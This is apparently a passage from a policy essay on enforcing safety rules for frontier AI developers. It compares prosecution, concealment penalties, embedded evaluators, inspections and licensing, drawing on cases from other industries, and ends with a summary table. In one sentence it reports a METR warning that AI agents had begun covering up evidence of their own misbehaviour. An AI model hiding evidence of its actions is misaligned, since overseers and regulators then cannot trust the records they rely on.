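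Some executives may also believe that a risky release is the responsible choice because a less careful competitor would otherwise release first. Smith and colleagues' results suggest that legal threats work largely through moral judgments. If so, the threat of prison might do less to deter an executive who sincerely believes the release is responsible than one who simply wants a bonus.

Junior staff would be easier to convict, and the operator of Uber's test car was convicted. But the engineers who run dangerous tests are also best placed to report a bad result. Prosecuting them could discourage those reports without changing decisions about staffing and deadlines.

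### Lying about tests and incidents

The cases against carmakers showed that lying is easier to prove than recklessness. AI developers tend to keep more detailed records than carmakers, including transcripts of what their models did. But those records may not stay reliable. In October 2026 METR warned that AI agents had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much a deception offence could miss. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company gave a central estimate just below two in the private version, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

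The public version was overconfident, but it matched the company's best estimate, so it would be hard to call a lie. An outsider could have noticed the difference only by reading both versions. If prosecutors could treat every such difference as evidence of a crime, staff would have a reason to stop writing down their doubts, as GM's staff avoided the word "stall".

Evaluators embedded at AI developers would make penalties for concealment more effective. If they raised the chance of discovering a cover-up from 5 percent to 50 percent, the penalty needed to make reporting cheaper than concealment would fall by 90 percent.

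A developer could still escape the penalty by never running a test that might reveal a danger. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR acknowledged in 2025 that disclosure rules might encourage developers to avoid discovering risks, and suggested sharing some findings only with governments or trusted intermediaries. This would protect trade secrets and spare companies some embarrassment, but they would still have a reason to avoid testing, because a regulator that received the findings could delay a release.

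A better remedy is to require specific tests, so that failing to run them is itself a violation. The law could also combine immunity for prompt reports with fines for failing to report, as Denmark's aviation rules do. For an AI developer, immunity should probably cover the employee who reports and not the company, which could otherwise avoid every penalty by reporting itself.

### Few companies, competing to release first

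OSHA can visit only a tiny share of the workplaces it regulates, but a government could station inspectors at every frontier developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* already covers four companies, which let METR test their most capable internal models and shared non-public information about how they monitor AI. High certainty of detection is therefore a realistic aim for AI, provided that inspectors can recognize violations.

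The small number of companies also makes it hard to learn whether enforcement works. If the industry had one serious incident a year and a new law halved the rate, the expected number over four years would fall from four to two. But even if the law did nothing, there would be a 24 percent chance of two or fewer incidents. Researchers would learn more by counting near misses, as long as companies reported them consistently.

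Competition makes precautions more expensive, because a developer that pauses to run tests may lose customers to one that does not. It may also discourage disclosure, because investors could punish the first AI developer to admit a serious failure more than later ones, as they did with carmakers' recalls. Requiring every developer to report on the same date would reduce that disadvantage. The requirement would not bind competitors in countries without it, which is one reason developers give for wanting international agreements.

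There is also no settled engineering standard for judging a developer. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that inconsistent testing methods make results hard to compare, and that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. OpenAI told NPR that no standards existed for embedded evaluations, although Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Without an accepted testing standard, a developer accused of recklessness can argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. South Korean judges reduced the Aricell sentences partly because the detailed safety rules had gaps.

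Governments may also hesitate to punish companies whose models they rely on. A threat to shut down a leading AI developer would be hard to believe, like a threat to exclude a large drug maker from Medicare. A regulator could more credibly threaten to suspend one model or delay the next, since customers could keep using the developer's other models.

### Licensing and the cost of caution

A licensing system would require a developer to show that a model was safe enough before training or releasing it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed safety standards and duties to report to regulators, and discussed licences as one way of enforcing them. The main advantage of licensing is that a regulator can stop a model before it does irreversible harm.

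The evidence for licensing is indirect, because nobody has measured how much safer the public became when Cruise lost its permits or when the FAA limited Boeing's production. Licensing also depends on inspectors more than any other design does, because inspectors who cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one will approve some dangerous models and delay some safe ones.

The most common objection is that heavy regulation protects large companies. Testing that costs $50 million takes 0.1 percent of the revenue of a $50 billion company and 10 percent of the revenue of a $500 million one. Exempting small developers reduces this problem, but a small company has very little to lose in a disaster and so has less reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would restore some of that incentive, but the premiums would be hardest for small companies to afford.

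Caution can also harm people. If a model could have helped find a treatment, delaying the model hurts patients, who are less visible than accident victims. Epstein's argument about excessive precautions applies here, since a developer facing prison for an unforeseeable failure might well withhold a useful model.

Inspections need not be so costly, since Levine and colleagues found that they had no clear effect on jobs or sales in California. But a factory inspection may last only a day or two, and delaying a model's release for months would cost far more. The case for such a delay is strongest where the possible harm is irreversible.

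### Enforcement designs compared

The ratings of strength below refer to the evidence from the original setting, before any doubt about whether it applies to AI.

| Enforcement design | Main evidence | Strength | Main reason it might not transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors with legal access and power to order repairs | Random inspections in California cut injuries by 9.4 percent; accidents fell where mine inspections rose | Fairly strong | Dangerous behaviour in a model is harder to recognize than a hazard in a factory |
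| Voluntary embedded evaluators | METR has found vulnerabilities and disputed companies' conclusions | Weak; nobody has measured the effect on safety | Already used in AI, but companies control the access and can end it |
| Larger fines for ordinary violations | Accidents did not clearly fall after mine fines rose in 2007 | Moderate evidence that small fines achieve little | AI fines could be large enough to matter |
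| Publicity about violations | Johnson found 73 percent fewer violations at workplaces near a publicized one | Fairly strong | The effect depended on unions and local newspapers, and AI findings may be redacted |
| Prosecution of the company | Pooled effects were small and not significant; BP, PG&E and Boeing had later disasters or serious failures | Weak and mixed | AI models can cause harm that no employee intended |
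| Prison for executives | No significant fall in deaths under SAPA; managers in surveys fear personal punishment | Weak | Korean courts rarely imposed prison, so an enforced threat might do better |
| Penalties for concealment, with protection for staff who report | Danish reports rose about threefold; reported injuries jumped after American fines for poor records | Moderate for reporting, weak for safety | Developers could stop running tests that might reveal a danger |
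| Strict civil liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance | Reviews of lawsuits are inconclusive; San Diego's electricity company reformed after paying claims | Weak | A catastrophe could exceed the assets of developers and insurers |
| Licensing and power to suspend models | Permit and production limits imposed quick costs on Cruise and Boeing | Weak; no measured effect on safety | Regulators may lack expertise or depend on the companies they license |
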